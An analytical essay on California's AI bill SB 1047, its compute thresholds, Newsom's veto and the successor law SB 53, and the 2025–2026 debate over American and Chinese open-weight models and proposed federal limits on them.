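The bill also included a plan for a public cloud computing cluster called CalCompute, which Wiener said would let startups, researchers and community groups take part in developing large AI systems. The June version of the bill assigned the plan to the state's Department of Technology and allowed it to accept private donations for the project. The final bill assigned it to a consortium that would design a framework and report to the legislature by January 2026. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* adds that the consortium would try to have the University of California host the cluster.

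These provisions would have taken effect only if a later budget funded them, and that funding was doubtful. Calvin described the state's deficit as the worst in ages in nominal terms, and said that saving money was one reason for the August amendments. The bill guaranteed no researcher any computing time, though supporters could fairly say that it took academic research seriously.

Lambert preferred a federal programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set up a pilot under the National Science Foundation that gave researchers computing, data and models from companies and federal agencies. Lambert had used credits from the pilot and said they were nowhere near a major amount of computing. The order funded the programme only until the end of 2024, and a Senate bill to continue it had not left committee. He expected the programme to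 end on 1 January 2025 and thought its loss could set academic AI back by "months to years".

Lambert argued that academic labs were losing relevance so quickly that NAIRR might be useless if it arrived five years later. He wanted the programme to concentrate on language models, including outside tests of closed ones, and to leave applications such as weather forecasting for later. He opposed spending the money on one government model, because most of it would go to Nvidia and only a few people would gain the expertise. He also thought the programme had largely excluded the Department of Energy, the agency with the most relevant experience of running large computing systems. Lambert is not a neutral judge, since he works at a nonprofit lab of the kind he wanted the government to support, but his description of the shortage is plausible.

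Either programme could have helped researchers study existing open models and train smaller ones well below the bill's thresholds. Researchers would still have depended on companies for the weights of the largest models.

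## Compute thresholds, the veto and what followed

SB 1047 applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Lambert objected to these thresholds as well as to the duties they triggered. In his July 2024 essay for Interconnects, he argued that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do for a user, and that regulating models misses the products that companies sell.

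### Measuring training compute and getting round a threshold

The 10^26 figure came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Lambert mentions guesses that it was set just above the level of GPT-4. He says training compute is very hard to measure because data-centre chips do far less work in practice than they could in theory.

Two ways of counting the operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, give totals that differ by a factor of three. The first uses hardware time. DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to about 10^25 operations at the chips' peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, nearly 10^15 operations per second. The second uses the model's design, since training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion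 parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Developers know all of these numbers, so most companies could have worked out whether the bill covered them, but an outsider would have had more trouble checking on a secretive company.

Lambert's more serious objection is that developers can reach the same capability with less training. He wrote that if a law restricted his training compute, he would use more compute when the model answers questions, train several specialised models and connect them, or develop more efficient training methods. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, was already making the leading models smaller.

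SB 1047 let a company use as much training compute as it liked if it did the tests and took reasonable care. If Calvin was right in guessing that this would add less than 10% to costs, few companies would have weakened their best model to avoid the expense. The bill did leave a gap for distillation, because its definition of derivatives included only copies of a covered model in some form, and not small models trained from scratch on a large model's outputs.

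Ordinary progress threatened the threshold more than deliberate evasion did. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about one in eighteen of them for each token. DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. That is less than 6 percent of the bill's cost threshold, and the model's training compute was about 3 percent of the compute threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 405B on most benchmarks, although Meta had reported using more than eleven times as much compute for Llama. Lambert had predicted this kind of efficiency five months earlier.

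Supporters replied that the threshold only determined which developers had to assess their models, not which models were dangerous. It also spared small developers. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, called keeping barriers to entry low for startups a very good reason to treat the most expensive models differently. From 2027, a state agency could have updated the compute threshold by regulation.

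The power to update the compute threshold would have helped less than it seems, because the $100 million threshold would have stayed. Covering a model as cheap as DeepSeek-V3 would have required a new law. Supporters could accept this if dangerous abilities appear first in expensive models, since the state would then at least get a warning. But that warning might be short. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models only about four months behind the best closed ones.

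### Models and systems

Lambert's second complaint about the design was that a rule on models falls hardest on open developers, who publish only models. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who helped develop language model fine-tuning, had drawn a similar distinction in more detail a month earlier.

Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, distinguishes release, which means making a model's weights and code available to others, from deployment, which means running a system that uses them, whether for customers or inside the company. Howard argues that weights are a list of numbers, so publishing them harms nobody directly, and harm can occur only once somebody connects the model to something. He therefore wanted the law to regulate deployment but not release.

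Unlike Lambert, Howard was willing to keep a compute threshold. He would have applied it to the combined compute of all the models in a system, including merged and fine-tuned ones, so that developers couldn't avoid it by connecting many small models. The June text of SB 1047 may already have narrowed that loophole by accident. It defined an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a regulator could have argued that this covered a product made of ten models. Howard thought the same definition might exclude a base model, which only predicts missing words. He later learned from the Assembly's privacy committee that the drafters had used a definition meant for systems.

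His best example is Dolphin, a version of Alibaba's open model Qwen 2 that was fine-tuned for about 0.03 percent of the original training time. When a user asked about detention camps in Xinjiang, Qwen 2's output denied that they existed, while Dolphin's described mass internment. Howard concluded that nobody can show a model to be safe before release, so a law that requires this bans open release. But SB 1047 never required proof of safety, so his argument overstates the bill's demands. Like the Assembly committee's figures on GPT-4, the example also shows a change in behaviour, not a new dangerous ability.

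Howard concedes that another developer can always remove the safeguards from an open system, and that a law on deployment can only define what is illegal. That is enough for many ordinary harms, including his own example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme whose algorithm wrongly cut people's welfare payments. The government was the deployer, so a rule could have bound it. But such a law is not enough to stop someone who downloads weights to commit a crime. Mowshowitz argued that the ability to cause a catastrophe is a property of the model, and that nobody can enforce limits on its use once the weights are public. His argument is the stronger one for the harms SB 1047 addressed.

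### The veto message

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state senate, he made both of Lambert's points about design but did not mention open weights. He wrote that the key question was whether to base regulation on cost and compute or on a system's actual risks. He argued that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even a large system's basic functions.

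Newsom still wanted regulation, including safety protocols and enforceable consequences. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and said California might need to act alone if Congress did not. He also pointed to more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks" of AI. That phrase is close to Lambert's principle of regulating known harms, but Newsom wanted regulation to go beyond them.

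Lambert responded in Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*. He quoted the passages on smaller models and on deployment, and agreed with them. He wrote that legislators should work out how people use models before they regulate training, especially with models like OpenAI's o1, which does more computing while it answers. But he thought the veto had more to do with "messy political reasons", such as Nancy Pelosi's opposition, than with anything Newsom could say in public. He also thought most people had not cared about the bill, and he did not celebrate a defeat for AI safety, which he called central to the beneficial rollout of AI.

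Mowshowitz did not believe the message either, and he was much angrier about it. Newsom had earlier worried about a chilling effect on small developers, but now objected that the bill left them alone. Mowshowitz said that a lower threshold would of course not have made Newsom more likely to sign. He also thought Newsom had the point about basic functions backwards, because the bill dealt with whether a model was safe to release and did not regulate its uses after that, whereas rules based on use would burden every function they listed.

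He warned open developers that they would like Newsom's alternative even less. He expected a growing list of things that an AI must and must not do, as in the European Union, and expected whoever published a model to be held responsible for making it available. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, shared this fear and cited a California rule that required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. This is also a good objection to Lambert's position, because regulating systems instead of models helps open developers only if the law does not count publishing weights as supplying a system.

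### SB 53

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect in January 2026 and, like SB 1047, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It drops SB 1047's $100 million training-cost threshold and instead reserves its heavier duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

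These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, what they do about it and how they use outside evaluators. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report when it deploys a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. SB 53 also kept SB 1047's protection for whistleblowers and its plan for a public computing cluster.

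The legislature dropped nearly everything that had worried open developers:

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | Developer publishes its own policy; no general ban on release |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care, with damages and fines of up to 10 or 30 percent of compute cost | No new duty of care; fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
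| Copies modified by others | Original developer had duties covering derivatives | No rules on derivatives |
| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so a company that publishes weights must produce the same report as one that sells access. Companies must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but this duty does not cover released weights. If a company's tests find a serious danger, SB 53 does not itself stop the company from publishing the model, as long as the company's framework allows it and its disclosures are honest.

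One clause could still cause trouble for people who fine-tune, because it counts both the original training run and any later changes the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model" toward the compute total. If the clause is read literally, a startup that lightly fine-tunes someone else's very large open model might have the whole total counted as its own, which the August amendments to SB 1047 had ruled out. The startup would have only the lighter duties unless its revenue was above $500 million.

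SB 53 also gives a reason to doubt Newsom's explanation of the veto. He had said that a law aimed only at the largest models could mislead the public, but he then signed one with the same compute threshold and an added revenue test. He may have changed his mind, since the experts he appointed after the veto, including Fei-Fei Li, had recommended more transparency. But SB 53 differed from SB 1047 much more in the burden it put on developers than in the models it covered, so Lambert and Mowshowitz were probably right that size was not the main problem.

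### Chinese open models without the bill

Lambert had warned that slowing American open models would favour China, and Howard predicted that a restriction in California would make Americans rely more on Chinese software.

California never imposed the restriction, and Chinese developers took the lead anyway. Lambert's October lecture at Harvard, *Open Language Models* (2026), includes a timeline of key open-weight models. Of the eight he lists for 2023 and 2024, Meta made four and DeepSeek two. Of the ten he lists since January 2025, Chinese companies made nine and OpenAI made one, gpt-oss. The selection is Lambert's own, but the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) also calls Chinese labs the global default for open weights. Lambert's *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) dates the change to the previous twelve months, so most of it came before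 SB 53 took effect.

This makes SB 1047 look much less important to the outcome, because American companies lost the lead in models the bill would not have covered. Any of them could have built and published models the size of DeepSeek-V3 without coming near the thresholds, but they mostly did not. This does not refute Lambert, who said that slowing American open models would help China, not that China would otherwise fall behind.

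It is unclear whether any open model had passed both thresholds by late 2026. The largest releases of that year, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, are the most likely candidates, but efficient designs limit the compute used in training. A model that used 50 billion parameters per token would have to train on about 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than twenty times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own scored attempts at tasks, would add to the total compute.

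Lambert himself attributes the American shortage of open models mostly to money. In the 2026 Interconnects conversation *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, he said open models were hard to fund. Economists would expect a company like Meta to give models away if that made its other products more valuable, but Lambert objected that nobody had ever done this with something that cost a trillion dollars to make. He expected the gap between open and closed models to widen because the closed labs had more computing power, data and talent.

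American open models recovered somewhat in the autumn. On 17 October, Interconnects ran an article headlined "US open weights are back!" about Meta, which had published a model called Muse Spark Open. A month later, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) called this a major setback because Huang had funded open models generously and the funding would very likely stop. If one executive's departure can do that much damage, state law was probably never the main constraint on open models.

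### Proposed federal limits on open weights

By then the argument over open weights had moved to Washington. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a framework for testing advanced models before release. On 19 June Lambert and Kevin Xu argued in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that open models were the only counterweight to Anthropic and OpenAI. They wrote that American startups were already using Chinese open models every day, and that restricting them would push the rest of the world towards China. They wanted more support for American open models instead.

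Three weeks later Lambert was more alarmed. In *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026), he predicted that within six months the government would most likely ban or indefinitely delay any open model meaningfully better than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or the Chinese model GLM-5.2. He expected it to act out of fear of an open equivalent of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. He also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. The company was complaining that Chinese labs distilled its models, and he thought its proposed remedies would in effect ban nearly all Chinese open models from the United States. Anthropic replied to such charges that it had never advocated a ban on open weights. That doesn't contradict Lambert's claim, which was about the effect he thought the proposals would have.

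His argument against a ban had also changed since 2024. He now granted that open models with frontier capabilities posed a hard question, but argued mainly that one country could not answer it alone. If China still allowed a model, an attacker could download it there, while law-abiding American companies went without. Only a global agreement could set a ceiling, he wrote, and none was close. An American rule can delay an American release, but it has little effect on weights that a company publishes in Beijing. The success of Chinese developers therefore makes this argument stronger than his objections to SB 1047.

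Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. Two days later, Microsoft organised an open letter defending open weights. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies signed it and that OpenAI later became one of them. The letter (Microsoft, 2026) called distillation a widely used technique and asked for targeted legal remedies against unlawful copying instead of sweeping restrictions. The think tank Brookings compared a ban on Chinese models to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blamed for higher prices at home and Chinese dominance abroad.

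In early August the government's framework for voluntary reviews still exempted open models, although Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering including them. According to Mozilla, the federal government had debated and rejected a ban by September. Lambert's six-month forecast runs until January 2027, but it had already failed an obvious test in August, when GLM-5.3 came out with open weights. Lambert himself judged that the model had reached the level of Mythos.

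The release of GLM-5.3 also tested Lambert's view of the risk. In early October he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked as an open model in April, since little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3 appeared. He wrote this before a wave of disclosures of critical software vulnerabilities that people called Black October. The research group Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox.

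Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his claim on 30 October but said he was nervous about it. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and that the growing number of disclosures was partly due to defenders' work. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a period when the whole software industry would have to make expensive changes to how it works.
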